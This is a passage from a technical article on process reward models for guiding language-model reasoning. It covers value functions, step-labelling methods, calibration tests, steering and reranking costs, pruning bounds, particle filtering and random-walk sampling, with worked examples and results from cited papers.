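The average runs over completions written by the base model. Dividing the tilted probability of the longer prefix by that of the shorter one gives the exact rule for the next step:

π(next step | prefix) = p(next step | prefix) · V(prefix + next step) / V(prefix)

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls V a value function. If V is exact, sampling each step by this rule produces each complete solution with its tilted probability.

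A PRM's running total contains only part of V. When R is a sum of step scores, V splits into two factors:

V(prefix) = exp(λ · running total) · E[exp(λ · scores still to come) | prefix]

A system that uses only the running total omits the second factor. Suppose two opening steps are equally likely. The first scores 0.95, and every continuation of it is a single final step that scores 0.10. The second scores 0.80, and every continuation of it is a single final step that scores 0.95. At λ = 2, weighting by running totals selects the first opening 57% of the time. The exact rule selects it only 20% of the time, because the complete solutions score 1.05 and 1.75.

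PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success do look ahead, but adding up their scores still does not give V. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and v is the base model's chance of success from the prefix, then

V = 1 + v(e^λ − 1)

Only the latest v appears. At λ = 2, prefixes with success rates of 0.5 and 0.1 have values of 4.19 and 1.64, a ratio of 2.6. As λ grows, this ratio approaches 5, which is the ratio of the success rates, and the rule becomes Bayes' rule conditioned on a correct answer. The expectation depends on which model writes the completions, so a PRM trained on another model's completions estimates a different v.

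Bu and colleagues define an exact step reward as (1/λ) log V and contrast it with the usual PRM target, the expected reward. They state that best-of-N and beam search make the same choices with either one. This holds when the reward can only be 0 or 1, because V then rises with the expected reward, but it can fail for sums of step scores. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 0.9 with equal probability. The first has the higher expected reward (0.5 against 0.45), but at λ = 5 the second has the higher V (about 45.5 against 12.2), because V averages exp(λ × reward), which gives the 0.9 outcome much more weight.

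A search for the single best solution can fail even with an exact value function. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random strings of binary digits. In a version with 20 digits, every string that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore 1/512 after a first digit of 1 and 1/1024 after a first digit of 0. A beam search that ranks prefixes by expected reward and keeps at most 512 of them drops every string that starts with 0, so it ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling strings in proportion to their probability times their reward gives a reward of 1 a third of the time.

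The beam search fails because it needs the best reward reachable from each prefix, but the value function gives an average. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than sampling in some other cases.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) expresses V as a recursion, in which the value of a prefix is the average value of its possible next steps, weighted by their likelihoods. Computing V exactly is impractical for a language model because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Developers instead train a model to predict V from sampled completions, and that model's errors can accumulate over a long solution.

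A closer match to the true value function may not improve accuracy. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that repeatedly copies promising partial solutions and drops weak ones according to a PRM. When the method was used to make one prompt imitate another, a more accurate value estimate brought the output closer to the target distribution. But on competition mathematics, PRMs whose estimates implied a larger divergence from the target often gave higher accuracy. The paper does not explain this result.

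## Choosing and testing the process reward model

Developers train PRMs to estimate different things, so two PRMs can give the same step very different scores even when both work as intended. The formula that suits a score, the errors to expect from it and the way to test it all depend on what it estimates.

### What a step score can mean

A score can estimate whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The table shows all three measures for possible next steps in the egg problem, with invented numbers. A solution that begins "13 eggs left after breakfast" has a 25% chance of ending correctly, because the base model usually leaves out the muffins. A solution that begins by mentioning both breakfast and muffins has an 85% chance.

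| Solution so far | Next step | Step is correct | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 eggs left after breakfast | So Janet has 13 eggs. | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 13 eggs left after breakfast | Some of these go into the muffins. | 0.96 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Breakfast and muffins both use eggs | She eats 4 and bakes with 3, so she uses 7. | 0.05 | 0.92 | +0.07 |

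Each measure ranks a different step highest. The restatement scores highest on correctness because it is true, though it is useless. The step that swaps the two numbers scores highest on the chance of success, because the total is still 7 and the answer will probably be right. The reminder about the muffins scores highest on the change in the chance of success.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for scoring each step by how much it changes the solution's chance of success, which they call progress. In their example, a beam search can keep only two partial solutions. Ranking by chance of success keeps one whose latest step lowered its chance by 0.05, because it was already in a strong position, and drops a weaker one whose latest step raised its chance by 0.20.

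Their own search ranks partial solutions by

(base model's chance of success) + α · (change in another model's chance of success)

where α is a weight. They call the other model the prover, and it must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose two steps leave the base model with success rates of 0.10 and 0.20. A prover that gets four attempts and keeps a correct one if it finds it has success rates of 0.34 and 0.59, so the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.25. With 32 attempts the rates are 0.97 and almost 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.03. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, four attempts worked better than two or 32 for the two-billion-parameter model. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the smaller nine-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model itself.

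This search was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. Part of that gain could come from searching step by step, but the method also needed about an eighth of the computation of a beam search that used the chance of success alone. The benefit applies only to pruning. Over a finished solution, the changes in the prover's estimate add up to its last estimate minus its first, and Setlur and colleagues choose among finished solutions by the estimated chance of success.

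Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, combine correctness with the chance of success. They score a partial solution as

f = g + βh

where g aggregates the correctness scores so far, h is the estimated chance of success and β is a weight. One network produces both estimates through separate output layers. The motivation came from PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with planted errors. A model trained on correctness detected early errors better, and a model trained on eventual success detected late errors better. A plausible reason is that little remains to be predicted near the end of a solution.

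With Qwen2.5-7B, the combination reached an average best-of-N accuracy of 68.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for correctness alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.1% and 51.5%. Chen and colleagues also applied the formula to a publicly available PRM and outcome model. When choosing among 256 solutions, the two models together reached 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for the PRM alone and 51.4% for the outcome model alone. A designer can therefore try the method without training anything, but adding f to the log-likelihood requires setting two weights, β and λ.

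### How developers label steps

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps are labeled. Human annotators provide the most direct labels, but they are expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected the best-known set of human labels, PRM800K, for problems from the MATH benchmark.

Repeated completion, which labels a step by how many sampled completions reach the right answer, is cheaper and needs only problems with known answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba sampled eight completions and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. These labels depend on the model that writes the completions. If a correct step in a hard problem leads to the answer only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail in 66% of cases, and the step is labelled incorrect. If the model recovers from a mistaken step 20% of the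 time, the step is labelled correct in 83% of cases.

The remaining method is to have a language model judge each step. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this. On the ProcessBench benchmark, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step is right. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located the error in 62.8% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but in only 36.6% of flawed solutions to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, located the error in 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so a stronger judge should produce better labels.

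A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons for preferring one response to another with human experts' reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less. The comparison covered general conversation, code, STEM subjects and multilingual tasks, but not the labelling of reasoning steps, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

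The Qwen team trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested them with best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. In best-of-8, each PRM chose one of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The ProcessBench figure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
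|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Repeated completion (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotation (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection from the fewest examples, but Qwen's completion labels did slightly better in best-of-8 because that test counts only final answers. When the Qwen team checked solutions by hand, it found many right answers that rested on flawed steps, especially on hard problems. A PRM that correctly rejects those solutions loses best-of-8 accuracy. The best-of-8 differences are also small, and majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%.

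To build its released models, the Qwen team kept only solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000-example set remained. The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Evans and colleagues later used as their scorer, reached 67.6% in best-of-8 and an F1 of 73.5. But it detected just 53.9% of the ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer and a flawed step. The 72-billion-parameter version detected 58.1%, and every other PRM in the comparison detected fewer than half.

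Because of how the team labelled its training data, this model's score is best read as the probability that a step is correct. Some other PRMs behave more like outcome models. Four of them gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. When the earlier scores carry so little information, their sum may mostly reflect the number of steps.

### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, designed step scores whose sum has a definite meaning. Their model estimates h_t, the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. "Wrong" means that the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The score for a step is

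r_t = log(1 − h_t)

and the scores for a whole solution add up to

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)]

which is the logarithm of the probability that the final answer is right. If h is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 over three steps, the scores are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.02. Their sum is −0.18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.

Bayes' rule adds this quantity to the total log-likelihood, so a calibrated model of this kind has a natural weight of λ = 1. A harmless extra step has h = 0 and adds nothing to the bonus. But for an unfinished solution, the running total covers only errors already made and omits the risk of later ones.

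Training raises the product for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. For an incorrect solution, the model also learns to locate the first wrong step. Accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions on MATH500 was 38.2% without error locations in training, 47.6% with a tenth of the available locations, and 56.6% with all of them.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same data. When used to choose among 128 Llama-3.1-8B solutions to each MATH500 problem, conditional reward modelling reached 50.6% accuracy and an ordinary PRM reached 47.6%. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the grade-school problems, the ordinary PRM was slightly ahead, with 68.9% against 68.5%. Conditional reward modelling had a larger lead in beam search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, with 64.1% against 60.1%.

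The scores also separated correct from incorrect solutions better when Zhang and colleagues pooled solutions to different problems. That could help a system that uses one bonus weight for every problem, although they did not add likelihood to their scores. Their training labels came from repeated completion, so the model inherits those errors about where a solution went wrong.

### Unfamiliar problems and long reasoning

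PRMs get worse as problems get harder. The ProcessBench F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell from 82.4 on grade-school problems to 66.3 on Omni-MATH. For the PRM trained on Qwen's unfiltered completion labels, it fell from 74.0 to 19.8.

PRM scores also tend to overestimate the chance of success. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores with the share of completions that reached the right answer. The overestimates were largest for weaker base models and for problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition. Some of this gap arises because a correct step in a very hard problem deserves a high correctness score even if the base model will probably fail later. The PRM also has no information about which model will finish the solution.

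Park and colleagues reduced the error by replacing the PRM's output layer with one that predicts a range of success rates. They trained the new layer on the base model's own completions. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, extended this to a full probability distribution over success rates. The models they tested included two that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and write long chains of reasoning. Calibration improved substantially on MATH-500 and AIME problems, but only for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably.

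A PRM trained on one subject can work surprisingly well on another. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used PRMs trained on mathematics and on code to choose among candidate programs. The table shows accuracy on two coding benchmarks for an ordinary model and for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early long-reasoning model.

| Base model and benchmark | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
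|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 15.6% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, LiveCodeBench | 40.1% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, BigCodeBench | 50.7% | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, BigCodeBench | 54.6% | 54.2% | 53.1% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM for the ordinary model, so moving from mathematics to code was not the main obstacle. Both PRMs helped the long-reasoning model much less, and on BigCodeBench they did worse than majority voting. The two base models also differ in size and training, so long reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

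Models that reason at length try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, so a wrong step need not make the solution fail. A PRM is likely to have trouble scoring such reasoning if its training data contained few successful recoveries. This applies to PRMs trained on the Qwen team's completion labels, because the team deleted every step after the first one labelled incorrect. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) trains a scorer specifically for long thinking traces and compares it with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, among others. The reasoning models in the other tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable, so results for an older model may not carry over.

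### Checks before tuning the weight

Public benchmarks can help narrow the choice of PRM. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench classifies errors by type, and MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine and biology. But the solutions in these benchmarks don't come from the designer's base model, and a language model planted the errors in PRMBench. The designer therefore also needs to test the PRM on the base model's own solutions to problems with known answers. The following invented example has six solutions to one problem.

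| Solution | Answer | Log-likelihood | Steps | Mean step score | Sum of step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −38 | 5 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| 2 | right | −44 | 6 | 0.92 | 5.52 |
| 3 | right | −41 | 4 | 0.93 | 3.72 |
| 4 | wrong | −37 | 5 | 0.70 | 3.50 |
| 5 | wrong | −40 | 8 | 0.75 | 6.00 |
| 6 | wrong | −46 | 6 | 0.91 | 5.46 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution, in which the right solution scores higher. Random scoring would average 50%. Of the nine pairs here, log-likelihood ranks four correctly, the sum of step scores also four, and the mean eight. The PRM's scores are informative, but summing them hides this because solution 5 gets the highest total from eight mediocre steps. Both solutions in a pair must answer the same problem, or a PRM that gives easy problems higher scores would look accurate.

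The correlation between score and length can reveal such a fault. In the example, the number of steps has a correlation of 0.87 with the sum and −0.38 with the mean. Longer solutions may really be better or worse, so a correlation doesn't prove bias, and it helps to repeat the calculation on correct solutions only. If the PRM itself gives higher scores to long steps, changing the aggregation rule won't fix that. *CoLD* (2025) trains a separate estimator of the effect of length, then subtracts its output and a direct length penalty from the score.

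Testing calibration requires labels that match the score's meaning. A score for step correctness is compared with judgements of individual steps, and a score for the chance of success is compared with the base model's success rate over repeated completions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome. Expected calibration error groups similar scores and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate in each group. If ten steps score 0.9 and six are correct, the gap is 0.3. A PRM that always returns the overall success rate has no calibration error but cannot rank anything, so a calibration test can't replace the ranking test.

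Park and colleagues note that best-of-N and beam search don't need calibrated scores when the PRM alone does the ranking, because only the order matters. When log-likelihood is added, the size of the gap between two scores matters too. A PRM that gives scores of 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.90 and 0.50 keeps the order but needs ten times the weight to have the same effect. A different λ would correct this distortion if it were the same everywhere, but no single λ can correct it if it varies with problem difficulty.

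It remains to find out whether the PRM supplies information that the likelihood lacks. In the example, log-likelihood ranks five of the nine pairs wrongly. The mean step score gets all five right, and the sum gets three. With many problems, a designer can fit a logistic regression to pairs of one right and one wrong solution, listed in random order:

P(first solution is right) = σ(a · log-likelihood gap + b · step-score gap)

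The PRM adds little if b is not clearly above zero or if including the step-score gap doesn't improve predictions on new problems. This could happen when both models come from the same family and share weaknesses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for instance, started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

Pairs from the same problem are not independent, so error bars should come from resampling whole problems. Problems that the base model always solves or always fails provide no pairs, so a set of 50 problems may yield too few pairs to tell a useful PRM from a useless one.

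## Applying the bonus while the answer is being generated

A system can use the bonus to choose which finished solution to return or which partial solutions to continue. The formula is the same in both cases, but the same weight can lead to different answers.

### Reranking finished solutions

Reranking is best-of-N with the combined score:

1. Sample N complete solutions from the base model and save the log-probability of every token.
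2. Split each solution into steps.
3. Run the PRM on each solution and add up its step scores.
4. Multiply each sum by λ, add the log-likelihood, and return the solution with the highest total.

The log-likelihoods take almost no extra computation, because the base model computes them while it samples. Many systems sample at a temperature other than 1, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. The log-likelihoods should be saved from before that adjustment, or the likelihood term will describe a different distribution. Trying another λ only requires new arithmetic on the saved values.

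Reranking can't return a correct solution that the base model didn't generate, whatever the weight or PRM. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 16 samples will contain no correct solution 72% of the time.

### Steering step by step

Steering applies the combined score to every new step:

1. Sample several candidate next steps for each partial solution.
2. Stop each candidate where its step ends.
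3. Score the new step with the PRM.
4. Add the step's log-probability and λ times its score to the running total.
5. Keep the partial solutions with the highest totals and repeat until they are complete.

The system needs a rule for detecting the end of a step. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a blank line. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, found that this kind of rule often generalises poorly, so they cut the text every 30 tokens. Fixed lengths also make likelihoods easier to compare, because all unfinished solutions have the same number of tokens after each round. With blank lines, a solution with long steps tends to get a lower total likelihood because it has more log-probabilities to add up.

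Steering can find solutions that independent sampling would rarely produce. Suppose a problem has four hard steps and the base model gets each one right a quarter of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 256 tries, so 16 samples include a correct solution only 6% of the time. If the system instead samples 16 candidates for each hard step and the PRM always picks a correct one when there is one, it solves the problem 96% of the time. If the PRM instead picks a wrong candidate a tenth of the time, the success rate falls to 63%, because one wrong step spoils the whole solution.

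A steered search can also discard a correct path even when the PRM scores every step sensibly. In the egg problem with λ = 1, reranking gives the wrong solution A a total of −0.15 and the correct solution C a total of 0.45, so it returns C. A steered search that keeps only one partial solution has to choose between them after "13 eggs left". A's next step, "13 × 2 = 26", adds −0.41, while C's, "13 − 4 = 9", adds −0.67, so the search continues with A. It never reaches C's last step, whose bonus would have put C ahead.

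Keeping more partial solutions reduces this risk, especially at the start. In a pilot with 5,000 questions, many of them about images, Hu and colleagues measured how often the base model succeeded after each candidate step. The rates varied most in the early steps, so early choices mattered most. They argue that the PRM also has the least context for judging those steps. Their search starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the solution grows. With similar numbers of tokens, it was more accurate than both best-of-N and a search that always kept only the best next step.

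### What each use costs

Solutions to MATH500 problems averaged 18 steps in the tests of reward-guided speculative decoding. Suppose each step has 20 tokens and there are 16 candidates. Reranking samples 16 whole solutions, while steering keeps four partial solutions after each round and samples four next steps for each. The counts below exclude the problem text.

| | Reranking | Steering |
|---|---|---|
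| Steps the base model writes | 288 | 288 |
| Tokens the base model writes | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| PRM calls | 16 | 288 |
| Tokens the PRM reads, if it rereads earlier steps | 5,760 | 54,720 |
| Rounds of scoring | 1 | 18 |

The base model generates the same amount of text in both cases. Reranking needs only 16 PRM calls if the PRM can score all the steps of a solution in one pass. Steering needs a call for every candidate step, and the base model has to wait for the scores after each round. If the PRM caches its computation for earlier steps, it processes only the new ones, which brings its total back to 5,760 tokens.

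The PRM can easily require more computation than the base model. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With the models that Evans and colleagues used, the three-billion-parameter base model would need about 35 trillion operations to write the 5,760 tokens, and the seven-billion-parameter PRM about 81 trillion to read them. If the PRM reread every partial solution, it would need about 766 trillion. Reading takes less time than writing, though, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

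The number of PRM calls also depends on whether the bonus applies to steps or tokens. The search by Evans and colleagues tries more next tokens where the base model is uncertain. Without a PRM, it averaged 840 token expansions per MATH500 problem, compared with 1,200 for a beam search of width three. Scoring each expansion separately would take about 840 calls per problem.

### Pruning when future steps can earn a bonus

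Evans and colleagues also drop partial solutions that can no longer outscore a finished one. Their search first runs greedy decoding to get a complete solution with a known score. Later tokens can't raise a partial solution's total log-likelihood, so the search can safely drop it once that total is below the score of a finished solution.

This test is no longer safe with a bonus. In the egg problem at λ = 1, solution A finishes at −0.15, while solution C is at −0.41 after two steps. The test would drop C, even though C's last step would add −0.11 in log-probability and 0.97 in bonus, bringing its total to 0.45.

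To correct the test, let ℓ be a partial solution's log-likelihood, R the sum of its step scores so far, and m the largest number of steps that can still follow. Its final total will be

ℓ + λR + (future log-probabilities) + λ · (future step scores)

The future log-probabilities add at most 0. Each future score is at most 1, so together they add at most m. The final total therefore can't exceed

ℓ + λ(R + m)

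and the search can safely drop the partial solution only if this ceiling is below the best finished total. For solution C with one step to go, the ceiling is 0.59, so the corrected test keeps it. If the system divides the log-likelihood by length to the power α, ℓ in the ceiling becomes ℓ/T^α, where T is the maximum length. Dividing a negative number by the largest possible length gives the highest value it could reach.

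The corrected test removes fewer candidates, and m determines how many fewer. Evans and colleagues limited solutions to 400 tokens. With one score per token and λ = 0.1, the future bonus at the start could be as much as 40 nats, about as large as the log-likelihood of a typical 200-token solution such as P or Q, so the test would rarely drop anything early. With one score per step and a limit of 20 steps, the future bonus would be at most 2 nats.

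Evans and colleagues say they can prune safely because they limit the reward for each step. However, the upper bound in their pseudocode leaves out future rewards, and they don't give a corrected version. Their search also keeps only a limited number of top-scoring candidates after each token, so it could still discard the best solution even if the pruning test were safe.

Other ways of combining step scores need a smaller correction or none. If the bonus is the sum of the log scores or the minimum score, later steps can't raise it, so the running total is already a ceiling and the old test works unchanged. If the bonus uses only the last score, the ceiling is ℓ + λ, however many steps remain.

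### How small errors build up

Steering uses the scorer many times in a row, so even small errors can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues show how this can happen when a sampler picks each next step in proportion to its likelihood times a slightly inaccurate estimate of the resulting prefix's value.

In their example, the base model writes strings of H symbols and picks a, b or c with equal probability each time. The target is the base model's distribution restricted to strings without c. Each remaining symbol avoids c two thirds of the time, so a prefix of h symbols without c has a value of

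(2/3)^(H − h)

and a prefix with a c has a value of 0. Now suppose the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest symbol is a, and is otherwise exact. The sampler still never picks c. But it picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), when the correct probability is 1/2.

With ε = 0.1, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time. The table shows the effect on strings of different lengths. Distance here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

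| Length of string | Average number of a's in the target | Average number from the sampler | Standard deviation in the target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 9.4 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length H, but the normal variation grows only as √H. Their ratio therefore grows as ε√H, and so does the distance until it approaches its limit of 1.

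A 10% error does little harm in an 18-step solution. But if the estimates after an "a" were twice the true value, the distance at 18 steps would be 0.54. All the sampler's strings are valid in this example, so the error affects only how often each one appears. In reasoning, the same kind of bias could favour wrong solutions.

In another of their examples, the scorer is always one step late, so its estimate for a prefix is the true value of that prefix without its last symbol. All candidates for the next symbol then get the same value, and the sampler does no better than the base model. But the late estimate does show whether the previous symbol was a good choice, which a sampler could use if it were able to go back.

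### A random walk that can delete steps

The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, called VGB, can delete the latest step as well as add a new one. At each move it assigns these weights:

- adding a step: the step's likelihood times the estimated value of the longer prefix
- deleting the latest step: the estimated value of the current prefix

It then picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. In the analysed version, the walk also stays in place half the time, which the proof requires.

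In the three-symbol example with ε = 0.1, suppose the latest symbol is b. Relative to the value of the current prefix, adding a has a weight of 0.55, adding b has a weight of 0.50, and deleting the b has a weight of 1.00. If the latest symbol is a, deleting it has a weight of 1.10. The overestimate makes the walk more likely to add an a, but also more likely to delete it afterwards.

These effects cancel exactly in the long run. The weight for adding a step, times the base model's probability of the shorter prefix, equals the weight for deleting that step, times the probability of the longer prefix. Both products equal the longer prefix's probability times its estimated value, so an error in that value changes how often the walk adds the step and how often it deletes it by the same amount. From a complete solution the walk can only go back, so the share of time it spends there is proportional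 to the solution's likelihood times its estimated value. If the values of complete solutions are exact, the walk visits them in the target proportions, even when the values of partial solutions are wrong.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this happens reasonably fast. If every estimate for a partial solution is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the number of moves the walk needs grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. A single run may stop at an incomplete solution, so the system may have to repeat it about H times, raising the total to roughly H³. They note that a modified walk would bring the total back to H².

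When the target is the base model tilted by a sum of PRM scores, the system can meet the requirement for exact final values because it can compute that sum for any finished solution. The walk then corrects errors in predicting future scores, but not errors in the scores themselves. When the target is correct answers, the system doesn't know the exact final values. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. If the estimates are accurate on average over the target distribution, the walk is unlikely to give typical target solutions far too little probability, but the bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵.

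In practice the walk stops at the first complete solution, which is faster but loses the guarantee. In one test, a small language model had to complete strings of balanced brackets from an unusual opening, with 3,000 completions drawn by each method.

| Method | Average moves | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Stepwise sampling by likelihood and value | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
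| Best of 8 candidates for each symbol | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Walk with deletions | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| Walk with deletions and momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

The momentum version is less likely to switch between adding and deleting. Allowing deletions raised accuracy well above that of stepwise sampling, but without momentum this took 23 times as many moves. The walk's advantage is that it finds many different correct answers. A system that needs only one would do at least as well by taking the best of eight candidates each time.

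Results on other tasks were more mixed. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the walk matched the target distribution of lengths better than stepwise sampling did, but the two methods did about equally well on the types of objects and the variety of test cases. When the same model had to write a sentence without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini more often rated the walk's sentences as more coherent. None of these tasks involved written mathematical reasoning, so the benefit for PRM-guided solutions is still unknown.

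### Resampling partial solutions

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses random selection without deletions. Its method, particle filtering, treats a step's PRM score as the probability that a reader would accept the step. The goal is to sample solutions from the base model given that every step is accepted, which is the same target as the Bayes formula with the product of the scores.

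The method keeps N partial solutions, called particles. The base model adds a step to each one, and the PRM scores the result. The system then draws N particles from these at random with replacement, favoring higher scores, so some particles are copied and others are dropped. Sampling from the base model already accounts for likelihood, so the system doesn't add it again.

In the published pseudocode, the chance of drawing a particle is proportional to the exponential of its score instead of the score itself. For solutions with the same number of steps, repeating this after every step is meant to sample from the base model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of the summed scores, which corresponds to λ = 1. This favors high-scoring steps less strongly than the product does. The egg steps that score 0.94 and 0.10 differ by a factor of 9.4 under the product, but only 2.3 under the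 exponential.

Suppose four particles all begin with "13 eggs left". Three continue with "13 × 2 = 26" and one continues correctly with "13 − 4 = 9". If the PRM scores the correct step higher, a beam search that ranks particles by PRM score will keep it, while resampling loses it about 10% of the time. If the two scores were swapped, a beam search that kept one particle would always drop the correct step, while resampling would still keep at least one copy 42% of the time. Resampling therefore loses some accuracy when the PRM is right but gives some protection when it is wrong.

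Puri and colleagues report that on competition problems from MATH500 and AIME 2024, accuracy rose 4 to 16 times faster with additional computation under their particle method than under deterministic searches. With four particles, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was more accurate than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, and with 32, the seven-billion-parameter version reached the level of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the system reuses its computation for shared openings, generating the text takes about as much work as writing N complete solutions. These comparisons test the method of selecting particles, but they don't measure how much likelihood contributes, because the deterministic searches also drew their candidates from the base model.

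### Calling a larger model when a step scores badly

Reward-guided speculative decoding uses PRM scores to decide which of two models should write each step. A small draft model writes the step first. If the step scores at least 0.7, the system keeps it. Otherwise, a larger model writes a replacement. Both models decode greedily, so likelihood determines what each one writes. The system needs one PRM call per step, or about 18 for a typical MATH500 problem.

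Ordinary speculative decoding also starts with a small model's draft, but the larger model checks every token against its own probabilities, so that the output follows the larger model's distribution. This check can reject a correct step just because the larger model assigns its wording a low probability.

A 7-billion-parameter draft model paired with a 72-billion-parameter model, both from the Qwen2.5-Math family, reached 88.0% accuracy on MATH500. The larger model alone reached 85.6%, and the pair used up to 4.4 times less computation. Majority voting over 64 solutions from the smaller model also reached 88.0%, but it averaged 69.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for the pair. When a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model was paired with a 7-billion-parameter model, the draft model solved 48% of the MATH500 problems without help from the larger one.

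The method was less reliable with general-purpose models. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, average accuracy fell slightly, from 59.9% for the larger model alone to 59.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 28.8% to 20.2%. Choosing the threshold separately for each benchmark raised the average to 62.1%, so 0.7 was a poor setting for some of them.

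The paper also proposes a version that uses both likelihood and PRM scores to accept or reject a draft step. It would accept the step with probability

c · r · P_large / P_draft

capped at 1, where r is the PRM score, P_large and P_draft are the two models' probabilities for the step, and c is a constant. The draft model has already sampled the step with probability P_draft, so this factor cancels. As long as the cap doesn't apply, the accepted steps follow a distribution proportional to r · P_large, which is Bayes' rule with the larger model as the base model. The replacements for rejected steps would still come from the larger model without any adjustment for their PRM scores. The published experiments cover only acceptance rules that ignore the likelihood ratio, so they don't show whether adding it improves accuracy.

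## What happened to accuracy when the weight was varied

The most direct test of a PRM bonus is a small experiment in an appendix of Evans and colleagues' paper. Experiments with other scorers covered a wider range of weights and usually many more questions, so they show better how accuracy rises and falls with the weight.

### Two small bonuses on 50 problems

Evans and colleagues ran their search on 50 of the 500 problems in MATH500, once without a bonus and once at each of two weights. The search kept at most five partial solutions at a time. The 95% confidence intervals below were calculated from the number of correct answers.

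| Bonus weight λ | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 of 50 | 32% | 21–46% |
| 0.05 | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| 0.1 | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |

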